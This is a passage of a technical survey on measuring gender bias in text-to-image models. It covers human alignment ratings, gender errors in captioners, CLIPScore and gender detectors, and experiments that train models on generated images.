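Lee and colleagues tested alignment by gender more directly by swapping gendered words in COCO captions, for example changing "People staring at a man on a fancy motorcycle" to "People staring at a woman on a fancy motorcycle". They generated images from both versions with 26 models, and at least five crowdworkers rated how well each image matched its caption, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). A lower average rating after the swap meant that the model followed prompts about women less well.

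Ratings fell for around half of the models when Lee and colleagues changed the gender in the captions. The same happened in separate tests that rewrote the captions in African American English or added typos. Chance would also produce this pattern, because if a change made no difference, random variation would lower the rating for about half the models and raise it for the rest. The size of the drops matters more, and the one that the researchers single out, 0.25 points for a model called Openjourney, came from the change of dialect rather than gender.

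The swap only replaced male words with female ones. The original captions describe what men were doing in photographs, so the female versions may contain more counter-stereotypical scenes. A drop in ratings could mean that a model is worse at drawing women, or that it is worse at drawing anyone in an unexpected role. Changing captions about women to describe men would help separate the two explanations, because those ratings should also fall if unexpected roles cause the drop.

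CLIP-based scores are an unreliable substitute for human ratings of alignment. Across all their models, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIPScore and human ratings, so the score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in those ratings. This is a reason for caution about a result in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) that appears to favour women. The study used 34 prompts that named a gender, with 100 Stable Diffusion images for each. Four of the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores named men: a male electrical engineer, professor, dentist and football player. The fifth named a female photographer. But even if gender had no effect, at least four of the bottom five would share a gender about a third of the time. The result also doesn't fit the stereotype pattern, because models readily draw people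 in those four jobs as male.

The most recent human ratings come from *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of beauty stereotypes. Its prompts, such as "a man with a hooked nose", described a man, a woman or a non-binary person with a feature that GPT-4 had classed as positive, neutral or negative. For each of 300 prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite each made one image from the prompt itself and one from a language model's longer description of it. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK rated the images, with three people scoring each image from 1 (does not match at all) to 6 (perfect match).

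Gender had a statistically significant effect on the ratings, and so did its combination with the type of feature. Dinkar and colleagues report that images of women from negative prompts matched their prompts best, scoring 0.47 points higher than images of men from negative prompts and 0.61 higher than images of men from positive ones. Among images from positive prompts, those of women also scored 0.47 points higher than those of men. These differences are modest, since ratings within each group typically varied by about 1.8 points. None of the study's four largest differences involved neutral prompts, so the pattern may not extend to them.

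The direction of the gaps is less certain than their size. Dinkar and colleagues report the first comparison as −0.467, with men listed first and women second, but don't say which average they subtracted from which. They interpret the minus sign as a higher rating for the women, but statsmodels, the statistics package they used, normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If their table reproduces its output unchanged, the images of women from negative prompts matched their prompts worst rather than best.

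## Gender bias in the captioners and scores used for measurement

Most comparisons of alignment for women and men use a second model to analyze the images, whether a captioner, a gender classifier or CLIP. These models also learned from captioned pictures and make gender errors of their own. If images of women score lower, the cause may be the images, the captioner, or the way the score compares pictures with text. Statisticians call this an identification problem because researchers can't tell from the score alone which cause is responsible.

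### Two measurements and four unknown error rates

Suppose a captioner always names a gender. Let g(W) be the share of images from "woman" prompts that actually show a man, and g(M) the share from "man" prompts that show a woman. Let c(W) be the share of pictured women whom the captioner calls men, and c(M) the share of pictured men whom it calls women. A caption contradicts its prompt when exactly one of the two models gets the gender wrong, so

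mismatch for "woman" prompts = g(W) × [1 − c(M)] + [1 − g(W)] × c(W)

mismatch for "man" prompts = g(M) × [1 − c(W)] + [1 − g(M)] × c(M)

Mismatch rates of 8% for women and 2% for men could come from a generator that draws the wrong gender at those rates and a captioner that makes no mistakes. They could also come from a perfect generator and a captioner that misidentifies the gender of 8% of women and 2% of men. The two measured rates aren't enough to determine the four unknown ones, which are the generator's and the captioner's error rates for each gender.

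People can label the images to determine whether a mismatch comes from the generator or the captioner. Suppose they find a man in 30 of 1,000 images generated from "woman" prompts. The captioner writes "man" for 28 of those 30 images, and also for 78 of the 970 images of women. The mismatch rate is 10.6%, but only 28 of the 106 mismatches are generator errors. The other two images of men count as matches because the captioner mislabelled them as women.

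Labelling is slow, so researchers also use other controls, each with a weakness:

| Control | What researchers do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Compare each label with the prompt and with the caption | People also guess when a picture is unclear |
| Real photographs | Measure the captioner's errors with no generator involved | Generated images may be easier or harder to read |
| Several captioners | Check whether the gap persists when the captioner changes | Captioners with similar training data can share errors |
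| Masked gender words | Replace "man" and "woman" with "person" in prompt and caption, then score again | Masking also hides real gender errors |

Masking matters because overlap scores are lower for correct captions that use a gender-neutral word where the prompt uses a gendered one. With the simplified score from the umbrella example, "a person holding an umbrella in the rain" gets 0.75 against the prompt with "woman", the same as a caption that wrongly says "man". A captioner that writes "person" more often for women than for men would therefore create a gap in scores even if all its captions were correct.

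*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) avoids this by scoring each caption against both the original reference and a gender-neutral version, and keeping the higher score. The "person" caption then gets 1.00 and the "man" caption stays at 0.75. Masking both texts would give both captions 1.00, so any gap left after masking must come from objects, actions or wording.

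Another check uses photographs in which nobody can tell the person's gender. *BioPro* (2025) counts how often a captioner names a gender for 3,410 such photographs from COCO, in which the person is partly hidden or facing away. A captioner that names one must be relying on something other than the person's visible gender.

### Captioners that guess from the surroundings

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that a standard captioner of the time misidentified women's gender far more often than men's. On COCO photographs, it described 34.1% of women as men and 4.2% of men as women. It used a gender-neutral word for about a fifth of each group. Its training photographs showed roughly three men for every woman.

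The captioner also used nearby objects to choose gendered words. When human captions mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% used a male word for the person, compared with 81% of the captioner's captions. For a person and an umbrella, the share using a female word was 40% in human captions and 64% in the captioner's.

To see which parts of a picture mattered, Burns and colleagues blocked out one small region at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct gender word. The most influential region lay on the person in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for a region chosen at random. When they covered the person completely, leaving little but the background, the captions still mentioned men more than 3.45 times as often as women. Guessing men more often is partly reasonable, since men also outnumbered women in the test photographs, but a caption based on such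 a guess isn't evidence of what the picture shows.

Because of this tendency, gender-to-context bias in the images could raise measured prompt-caption alignment. If a captioner associates umbrellas with women, it will name the gender correctly more often when the generator draws women with umbrellas. A generator that draws women on motorcycles may follow its prompts just as well but score lower.

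Captioners can also get the gender right and the occupation wrong. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) ran ClipCap, a captioner built on CLIP, on photographs of chefs. The word "chef" appeared in 17% of the captions for women and 36% of those for men. In a second set of photographs, from an image search, the figures were 0% and 33%. Yet 24% of the captions for women in that set mentioned a "chef's" hat or uniform, compared with 13% of those for men, so the captioner apparently recognised the clothes without calling the wearer a chef.

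In pictures that Ali and colleagues picked by hand, a captioner described a man repairing a car as "fixing a car" and a woman doing the same as "kneeling over a car". A check of gender words would not detect such omissions. Average overlap scores did not reveal them either, as the researchers found no difference between women and men on any of the usual caption metrics in a larger set of ordinary photographs.

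They call the chef figures preliminary, for good reason. The gender labels for the first set of images came from CLIP, and ClipCap generates its captions from CLIP's image vectors. If CLIP is more likely to label a picture male when it is strongly chef-like, the labels and captions would be skewed together, and the gap could be partly an artefact. The second set was flawed for a different reason, because some of the women in it were cartoons.

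Captioners now make gender errors on ordinary photographs much less often. On COCO, Jung and colleagues measured overall error rates of 2.10% for ClipCap and 1.15% for BLIP, which Vice and colleagues used to caption generated images. The error rates for women and men differed by 2.20 points for ClipCap and 1.72 points for BLIP, with margins of error nearly as large.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six newer open vision-language models on 1,065 COCO photographs of women and 1,065 of men. It also gave the models pictures of two people with an unfinished phrase, such as "the doctor and", and checked whether "his" or "her" was the more probable next word. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

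| Model | Captions | "His" or "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −8.10 |
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | −45.36 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | +35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.19 | +3.64 |

The gender gaps in caption errors were very small. Idefics3 made about 18 more errors on women than on men, and Qwen3-VL made two more on men. In a second collection, with 119 photographs of each gender, no gap exceeded two photographs.

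The pronoun gaps are far larger for some models, and they go in both directions. One reason may be that Xiang and colleagues count a caption with no gender word as correct, whereas the pronoun test forces the model to pick a gender. A model that looks fair as a captioner may therefore be a poor choice for labelling gender, as is clearly the case for Phi-3.5-vision and MiniCPM.

COCO probably also makes captioners look more accurate than they are on other images, because many of them were trained on it. FIBER, a captioner fine-tuned on COCO, made gender errors in 1.4% of its captions there. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that its error rate was 6.3% on web pictures of people with particular jobs, activities and objects. Those pictures are closer than COCO's to the images that bias researchers generate. If a study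 of generated images finds a gap of one or two points in gender words, the captioner's errors could have caused all of it.

### When CLIPScore prefers the wrong caption

Scoring an image directly against its prompt avoids the captioner but introduces CLIP's own associations. Qiu and colleagues measured these with 92,049 pictures covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. Each picture had a correct caption, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and a wrong one with the gender swapped. For each concept they calculated

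accuracy = share of pictures for which the correct caption gets the higher score

separately for women and men, and counted the concept as biased if the two accuracies differed significantly (p < 0.05).

CLIPScore was biased on 51.8% of professions, 61.5% of activities and 51.3% of objects, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The bias mostly followed familiar stereotypes: CLIPScore was more accurate for women on "necklace" and "makeup artist" and for men on "miner" and "basketball". In one example, the wrong caption scored 0.75 and the correct one 0.72. A concept counted as biased if it showed a detectable difference, and because most concepts had more than 150 pictures, some of those differences may be small.

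This makes CLIPScore least reliable for the generated images that bias researchers most need it to score. If a model correctly draws a woman for "a woman who is a miner", CLIP may rate the picture as a better match for "a man who is a miner". A CLIP-based check could then record an error that the generator didn't make. It could also miss a real error, such as a man drawn for "a woman who is a makeup artist".

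Five word-overlap metrics, including CIDEr, showed no bias on any concept. This was almost guaranteed, because the reference caption stated the right gender and only the correct caption repeated it. "A woman who is a doctor" scored 0.61 on CIDEr against a reference about a woman, while the version with "man" scored 0.33. Adding CIDEr to CLIPScore also removed the measured bias, since a CIDEr difference of that size outweighs the few hundredths by which CLIPScore may favour the wrong caption. But overlap metrics compare two texts, so a researcher has to caption a generated image before using one, which reintroduces the captioner's errors.

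Qiu and colleagues also compared FIBER with a version whose gender bias they had reduced. Both averaged 66.2 on CLIPScore (here on a scale of 0 to 100), and the more biased model's caption scored higher for 53.7% of pictures. On COCO, their CLIPScores were again almost equal, at 76.3 and 76.2, but the less biased version scored higher on CIDEr, by 147.0 to 132.2. Xiang and colleagues likewise report that CLIPScore barely changed while captioners' gender errors shifted.

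Training a captioner to maximise a score that overlooks gender errors can also increase those errors. When the researchers trained FIBER to maximise CLIPScore, its CLIPScore rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but its gender errors on the web pictures rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. The rise on COCO, from 1.4% to 1.6%, could be chance.

### How an all-male generator outscores a balanced one

With a neutral prompt, neither gender is wrong, so a fair alignment score shouldn't depend on which one appears. Kuchlous and colleagues tested this with photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. They scored all the pictures against "doctor" and then against "nurse":

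| Prompt | Pictures of men | Pictures of women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 |

Pictures of men scored 0.020 higher than pictures of women for "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". Because the pictures were the same for both prompts, better photographs of one gender can't explain both results. Differences in content still might, since CLIP could be responding to clothes if the men more often wore white coats and the women scrubs. Ruling that out would take pairs of pictures that differ only in the person's gender.

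Now suppose several generators produce pictures just like these, differing only in the share of men, p. The average score for "doctor" is

S(p) = 0.800 × p + 0.780 × (1 − p)

A generator that draws only men scores 0.800, and one that draws equal numbers of men and women scores 0.790. For "nurse", a generator that draws only women scores 0.833, and a balanced one scores 0.8025. In both cases the stereotyped generator scores higher, even though the example is set up so that its pictures are no better.

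The advantage over the balanced generator, calculated from Kuchlous and colleagues' averages, is about 1.3% for "doctor" and 3.8% for "nurse", although they report over 5%. Even a 1.3% advantage could change a ranking. Their scores are near 0.8, which suggests that they multiplied the cosine by 2.5, as in the original CLIPScore. If so, the 0.010 advantage for "doctor" is 0.004 in raw cosine, twice the difference between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' clothing test when prompts named no item.

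The same photographs put a lower limit on CLIPScore's error. Kuchlous and colleagues call a score multiaccurate if, for each group of images,

|average true alignment − average score| ≤ α

where α is the largest error allowed. If pictures of women and men truly match "doctor" equally well, both averages must lie within α of the same true value. With averages 0.020 apart, α must be at least 0.010. For "nurse" it must be at least 0.0305. They also prove the converse: if a score is multiaccurate and the true alignment is equal, no change in the mix of men and women can move a generator's average by more than α from the truth.

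Multiaccuracy is still a weak guarantee, because it concerns only averages. A score could rate every picture of a man perfectly and give every picture of a woman 0.5. If the true values for women are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average for women is exactly right. But a good generator makes mostly pictures with true values above 0.5, and this score would underrate all of those that show women. Kuchlous and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires the average to be right at every level of true quality.

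The problem may start in their text vectors. Of 12 occupations, CLIP places the plain name closer to the male version for nine, including "firefighter" and "chef", and closer to the female version for "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser". The embedding theorem dealt with how biased text vectors affect image generation, but they can also skew how images are scored.

As a remedy, Kuchlous and colleagues propose the subclass score. Instead of comparing a picture with "doctor", it compares the picture with "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeps the better match:

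subclass score = max[s(male doctor, image), s(female doctor, image)]

The generator's result is the average over its images. Suppose a picture of a woman scores 0.78 for "doctor", 0.75 for "male doctor" and 0.84 for "female doctor". Its subclass score is the highest of these, 0.84. If a picture of a man scores 0.80 for "doctor" and 0.84 for "male doctor", the two pictures tie on subclass score, even though the man's picture scores higher for "doctor" alone.

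In the researchers' test, the subclass score for both "doctor" and "nurse" stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. An alternative that averaged the image vectors before scoring them was about as biased as ordinary CLIPScore. *DebFilter* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea behind the subclass score. When its method turned generated men into women, the new images scored higher against a prompt that said "female" than against the neutral prompt. Images that still showed men tended to score higher against the neutral prompt.

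The subclass score has limits, some of which Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP may still match men to "male doctor" better than it matches women to "female doctor", and someone has to choose which groups to include. A non-binary person compared only with "male doctor" and "female doctor" may score poorly against both. Adding a group can raise the score but never lower it, so results based on different lists of groups aren't comparable. The method also suits only neutral prompts. If the prompt asks for a female doctor, taking the better of the two matches would not penalize a picture of a man.

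### How accurate gender detectors are

Studies that count men and women and tests of whether a model draws the requested gender both depend on gender detectors. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked seven detectors against human labels on 6,000 images. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 images for each of 100 neutral prompts. Two annotators labelled every image. They couldn't assign a gender to about 12% of them, usually because the image showed several people, nobody, or no visible face.

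The researchers summarised each model's bias as

bias = average over prompts of |men − women| / (men + women)

which is 0 if every prompt produces equal numbers and 1 if every prompt produces only one gender. By the human labels, bias was 0.752 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike. The table shows how far each detector's result was above or below those values, and how often it labelled clear images correctly.

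| Detector | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −8.8% | −4.0% | −4.9% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob | +9.0% | +8.8% | +27.0% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | +8.1% | +4.7% | +13.8% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2 | +5.9% | +3.4% | +4.9% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | +2.1% | no result | −5.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
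| MiVOLO | +0.9% | −1.9% | −2.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace | +1.5% | −0.6% | −5.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |

The largest error, 26.95%, came from CLIP-Prob on Dreamlike, where it reported 0.801 instead of 0.631 and so ranked Dreamlike, the least biased model, second. CLIP-Prob was the most accurate detector on the images it labeled. The problem was that it discards any image for which CLIP's confidence is below 90%, which removed 81% of the clear images.

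That left about three clear images per prompt instead of 17 or 18, and a sample that small raises the bias score on its own. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.2 on average with 18 images per prompt but 0.5 with three, because three images can never split evenly.

Every detector was less accurate on women than on men. With FairFace's error rates, a set with equal numbers of each would appear to be about 55% men. That is too small an error to explain the large majorities of men in studies of occupations, but it could account for a mild skew. If e(W) is the share of women whom a detector labels as men, and e(M) the share of men it labels as women, researchers can correct the count:

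true share of men = [measured share − e(W)] / [1 − e(W) − e(M)]

A measured 70% would become 67%. The correction works only if the error rates come from similar images.

The same asymmetry can make a model look less stereotyped than it is. If a model draws 20 women for "nurse", a detector that mislabels 12% of women will label two or three of them as men, and the measured bias for that prompt will fall from 1 to about 0.77. For 20 male mechanics, the measured bias would still be about 0.98. These errors can cancel out in the overall average. MiVOLO came close to the true bias of all three models, but its results for individual prompts were further from the human labels than FairFace's.

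In tests of whether generated images show the requested gender, the detector's errors can be larger than the effect. Jung and colleagues used BLIP-2 to label images from Stable Diffusion XL and found a 3.87-point gap between male and female prompts, which Zhao and colleagues also report. In Lyu and colleagues' test, BLIP-2's error rate was more than ten points higher for women than for men. BLIP-2 must have done better on Jung and colleagues' images, where neither gender's mismatch rate can have been much above 4%. But a labelling gap little more than a third as large as the one in Lyu and colleagues' test could produce the whole 3.87 points, even if the generator made no errors.

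Lyu and colleagues built a better detector by combining existing tools. A face detector first discards images without a clear face, a second program removes images with several prominent people and crops the rest to one person, and CLIP then labels the gender. The detector's bias values were within 0.5% to 1.2% of the human ones. They designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on other images. It was still more accurate for men (99.0%) than for women (92.4%).

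## What happens when models are trained on generated images

Captioners and gender detectors learned their errors about women largely from photographs collected from the web. The web now also contains generated images, so future models will learn partly from pictures with stereotyped objects and skewed proportions of men and women. Many researchers feared a loop in which biased images train a more biased model, whose images are then added to the next training set.

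The few experiments so far have found a clearer problem when developers add generated images to a real collection to balance the genders than when generated images replace real ones at random. With random replacement, the experiments don't show gender bias rising steadily as the share of generated images grows.

### The expected feedback loop

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) found that replacing human annotations with a model's outputs in the training data for later models can amplify biases already in the data.

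This amplification can come from how a model turns probabilities into labels. If 70% of the people in pictures of some activity are women, a model that always outputs the more likely label will output "woman" for every unclear picture. Labeling 70% of the unclear pictures "woman" and the rest "man" would reproduce the imbalance without adding to it.

Taori and Hashimoto also derived a limit on the amplification. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, and that a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ. Then

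bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose the bias settles at B. Model labels make up k/(m + k) of the training data and carry that bias, so the data is off by B × k/(m + k). The model adds at most δ, so B ≤ B × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives the limit B ≤ δ(m + k)/m. With δ at 2 percentage points and four model labels for every human one, the bias can't exceed 10 points, but there is no limit without human labels.

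However, this kind of loop reuses labels rather than images. Generated images introduce their own objects, backgrounds and flaws, while the captions used to generate them may still state the person's gender correctly. The result therefore gives reason to expect problems from training on generated images, but it doesn't show that they occur.

### Replacing real photographs in stages

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, ran the most direct test. They took two collections of captioned pictures, gave the captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 as prompts, and replaced a random share of the real pictures with the generated ones. If α is that share, each training image x comes from the mixture

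x ~ (1 − α) × p(real) + α × p(generated)

The values of α were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The captions and the number of images stayed the same, so only the images themselves changed.

One collection, CC3M, consists of web images with their alt text. Chen and colleagues used the approximately 2.77 million images that were still online to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They used the other collection, COCO, to train two captioners, ClipCap and a model they call Transformer, which has no CLIP component. They tested every model on real photographs.

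For OpenCLIP, the main test was image search. The model receives a caption and ranks all the test images by how well they match it. Recall at k for a group g is

R@k(g) = (captions whose own image ranks in the top k) / (all captions)

counting only captions of images that show group g. If 400 of 1,000 captions for images of men bring up the right image in the top five, R@5 for men is 40%. If the figure for women is 35%, somebody looking for a particular picture of a woman will fail more often. This makes the gap in recall a fairly direct measure of functional harm, at least for people who need pictures of women.

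On CC3M's validation images, the gap in R@5 between women and men narrowed as the share of generated images in the training data rose. On COCO, the gap fluctuated without a clear trend. Overall search performance barely changed, even when all the training images were generated. It was far below that of the original CLIP, which had about 130 times as much training data.

Chen and colleagues also ran two tests on photographs of faces. Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between the images of one group, and a high value means that the model distinguishes less between the group's members. The difference between women and men shrank as generated images replaced real ones in the training data. Person preference is the share of a group's images that match "a photo of a person" better than a description naming the group, such as "a photo of a woman". Men scored higher at some values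 of α and women at others.

Some results for other characteristics were worse. For example, the gap in search performance between age groups widened steadily. Half of the OpenCLIP tests of gender, age, ethnicity and skin tone showed no consistent pattern.

### What happened to the captions

For the captioners, Chen and colleagues measured stereotyping with a leakage score called LIC. It asks how easily gender can be guessed from a caption after every gendered word has gone. A program masks words like "woman" and "he", and a text classifier guesses the gender of the person in the picture from what remains. Then

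leakage = average over captions of (classifier's confidence if its guess is right, 0 if it is wrong)

LIC = leakage of the model's captions − leakage of the human captions

Suppose the masked caption is "a [person] holding a handbag" and the classifier predicts "woman" with 80% confidence. The caption adds 0.8 to the total if the picture shows a woman and nothing if it shows a man. A positive LIC, usually given in percentage points, means that the model's captions link gender to objects and activities more strongly than human captions do. A LIC of zero means that the model's captions are no worse than the human ones, which may also contain stereotypes.

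The gender error rate is simpler:

error = (captions with a word for the wrong gender) / (all captions)

These are the results, with CIDEr as the measure of caption quality:

| Generated share | ClipCap LIC | ClipCap error | ClipCap CIDEr | Transformer LIC | Transformer error | Transformer CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 5.0% | 105.0 | 3.6 | 11.0% | 92.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.7% | 105.1 | 7.6 | 12.1% | 92.1 |
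| 40% | 5.1 | 4.8% | 104.5 | 6.1 | 14.6% | 88.7 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 4.5% | 104.1 | 5.3 | 10.7% | 88.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 4.6% | 102.4 | 3.9 | 11.1% | 87.7 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 4.1% | 84.6 | 2.2 | 13.2% | 70.3 |

LIC doesn't rise steadily for either captioner. ClipCap's ends almost where it began. Transformer's more than doubles at 20% and then falls at every step, a pattern that a simple buildup of bias can't explain.

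ClipCap's error rate falls from 5.0% to 4.1% with only small reversals, although Chen and colleagues report no trend. Six values in random order would line up with α this closely, in either direction, about 3% of the time. The table has four columns of gender results, so one such pattern isn't strong evidence of a trend.

A captioner with a lower gender error rate is not necessarily less biased, because the rate pools women and men. The annotated COCO test photographs show 7,466 men and 3,314 women. On these photographs, a captioner that got the gender wrong for 10% of the women and 3% of the men would have an overall error rate of 5.2%. If it started writing "man" more often, it might get 12% of the women and 1% of the men wrong. The overall rate would fall to 4.4%, but the gap between the genders would grow from 7 to 11 percentage points. Captions with no gendered word also count as correct,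 so a captioner can lower its error rate by writing "person".

Caption quality dropped sharply only when all the real images had been replaced. With 80% generated images, CIDEr was only 2.5% lower than at the start for ClipCap and 4.7% lower for Transformer. Replacing the last fifth of the real images lowered it by another 17% and 20%, respectively. The low LIC scores at 100% are therefore not clearly an improvement. Vague or inaccurate captions reveal little about gender, so a captioner that described every image as "a person standing outside" would also have a low LIC score.

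The collapse did not show up in CLIPScore. ClipCap's score rose from 76.4 with real images to 78.3 without them, and Transformer's hardly changed. Chen and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode its prompts and ClipCap uses CLIP to encode its images, so training on generated images may simply teach ClipCap to write captions that CLIP scores highly.

### Bias already in the photographs, or blurred faces?

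Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a trend. One is that the datasets of real images are already biased in much the same way as the generated images, so replacing real images with generated ones changes little.

Other research makes this plausible. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found that the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of different kinds of people follows the share in its training images fairly closely. Generators also reproduce subtler features of their data. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a separate generator on each of three web image collections. A classifier could tell which collection a generated image's model was trained on 77.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for identifying the source of real images.

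The design of the experiment also makes this outcome more likely. Many captions state the person's gender, and Stable Diffusion usually follows them, so the generated pictures contain roughly the same mix of women and men as the originals. Seshadri and colleagues found that the model hardly amplified gender imbalances in occupations when the prompts were its own training captions. People who post generated images online may write prompts that don't state gender. If they type "a doctor" and publish whatever appears, the model's defaults will affect future training sets much more than they affected this one.

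Still, if the biases were similar, LIC should stay flat, but Transformer's rose from 3.6 to 7.6 and then fell to 2.2. Some of that change may be noise from training. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the captioning scores vary between runs. They also didn't test their explanation directly by counting the objects beside women and men in the original and replacement images.

The paper's other explanation is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurs faces, especially when several people are pictured together. A model can't learn much about gender or age from a blurred face, so it may treat demographic groups more alike. This fits the narrower gender gaps in search and self-similarity, but it doesn't fit well with the wider gap in search between age groups, since blurring should hide age too.

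Blurring faces could backfire for captioners. If the caption says "woman" and the face is unreadable, the captioner may rely more on her clothes or the kitchen behind her. Chen and colleagues show examples of blurred faces but didn't train a model on clear ones for comparison, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Why newer generators may behave differently

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and Chen and colleagues warn that later models may fix its flaws. If blurred faces narrowed the gender gaps, clear faces could widen them again. Clear faces could also help captioning models by giving them a better cue to a person's gender than an apron.

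In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared open image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each one to generate 500 images for each of 200 kinds of object and animal, trained a classifier on those images alone, and tested it on real photographs. When the prompt was just the name of the object or animal, classifiers trained on images from newer generators tended to perform worse, even though those generators followed prompts better. The newer generators' images clustered around a narrow, attractive style and covered less of the variety in real photographs.

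*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a similar result in a smaller comparison. Classifiers trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 correctly classified 59.2% of real photographs, compared with 55.9% for version 2.1 and 52.8% for XL.

Neither study measured gender, but less variety could easily make stereotypes easier to learn. When FLUX.2 Pro draws every laptop "for women" in rose gold, a model trained on those pictures gets a perfectly reliable link between the colour and the group. Detailed prompts reduce the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues got better classifiers from prompts that described the whole scene, and Chen and colleagues' captions fall between a bare label and such a description. No study appears to have repeated the replacement experiment with a current generator, so the result may differ.

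### A generator that learns from its own images

Chen and colleagues tested a single round of training, but a real loop has many. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) tested ten rounds in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*. They had Stable Diffusion generate images from 1,000 COCO captions, trained it further on those images, and repeated the process with the updated model. Before and after this training, they generated 100 images for each of ten occupations and used a classifier to label the gender of the people shown.

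The share of women in the generated images rose, even for occupations that the model already depicted mostly as women. Since this rise didn't depend on the starting balance, Hu and colleagues looked for a cause outside the training captions. They noticed that colours became more saturated with each round and suspected that the model associates vivid colours with women. When they reduced the saturation of the generated images after every round, the gender balance of most occupations moved back towards where it started.

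The loop changed the gender balance, but not by exaggerating the existing imbalance. The gender classifier may label saturated images as female, in which case some of the drift would be measurement error.

The loop also emptied backgrounds and removed objects that the captions didn't mention. This raised CLIPScore because the images contained less that was unrelated to the caption. Stable Diffusion's gender differences are most evident in those unmentioned objects, so ten rounds of training might shrink some object frequency disparities by removing the objects, though Hu and colleagues didn't count objects by gender.

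The concern that training on generated data worsens bias fits text better than images. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text based on short biographies. Disparities between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of declining quality appeared, so a developer who watched only general quality scores would have missed them. The effect was strongest when each model learned from its own output.

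### When added images give gender away

Developers also add generated images on purpose, often to correct an imbalance. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, show why this can go wrong. Take a collection for teaching a model to recognise smiles, with these invented numbers:

| | Real, smiling | Real, not smiling | Generated, smiling | Generated, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
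| Men | 900 | 100 | 0 | 800 |
| Women | 100 | 900 | 800 | 0 |

Each gender now has 900 smiling and 900 unsmiling pictures, so gender alone no longer predicts a smile. But all of the generated women smile and none of the generated men do, while most of the real women don't smile. Generated images carry faint traces that a model can detect and use, together with gender, to predict a smile without relying on the mouth.

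Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images avoids this. Write Y for the label (smiling or not), B for gender and G for the source (real or generated). If the real data links Y to B, then for every possible set of additions

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

This is because adding generated images doesn't change the real ones. In the real images, women still smile 10% of the time and men 90%, so the two rates can't both equal the overall rate. By the theorem, the shortcut exists if real and generated images differ, but a model won't necessarily use it.

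Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, found that models used a shortcut of this kind. They took COCO photographs whose captions mention gender, masked the person in each one, and used an image generator to fill in a new woman or man, leaving the rest of the photograph real. For each gender, they made 30 versions and kept the one that best preserved the original's objects and colours and matched the caption.

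Human raters found the objects that the person held or stood near similar to those in the original in 57% of images with this selection, but in only 9% without it. Repainting only the person evidently changes these objects too.

These images went into two training sets. The mixed set kept every real photograph and added a repainted copy with the other gender. The fully repainted set replaced each photograph with two repainted copies, one showing a woman and one showing a man, with no real people left in the masked area. Both sets showed each scene equally often with women and with men.

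Training on either the mixed set or the fully repainted set reduced bias, as measured by LIC, but the fully repainted set reduced it much more. For ClipCap, LIC fell from 2.2 with the original photographs to 1.7 with the mixed set and 0.3 with the fully repainted set. For BLIP-2, it fell from 4.7 to 3.8 and 2.5, respectively. Caption quality hardly changed.

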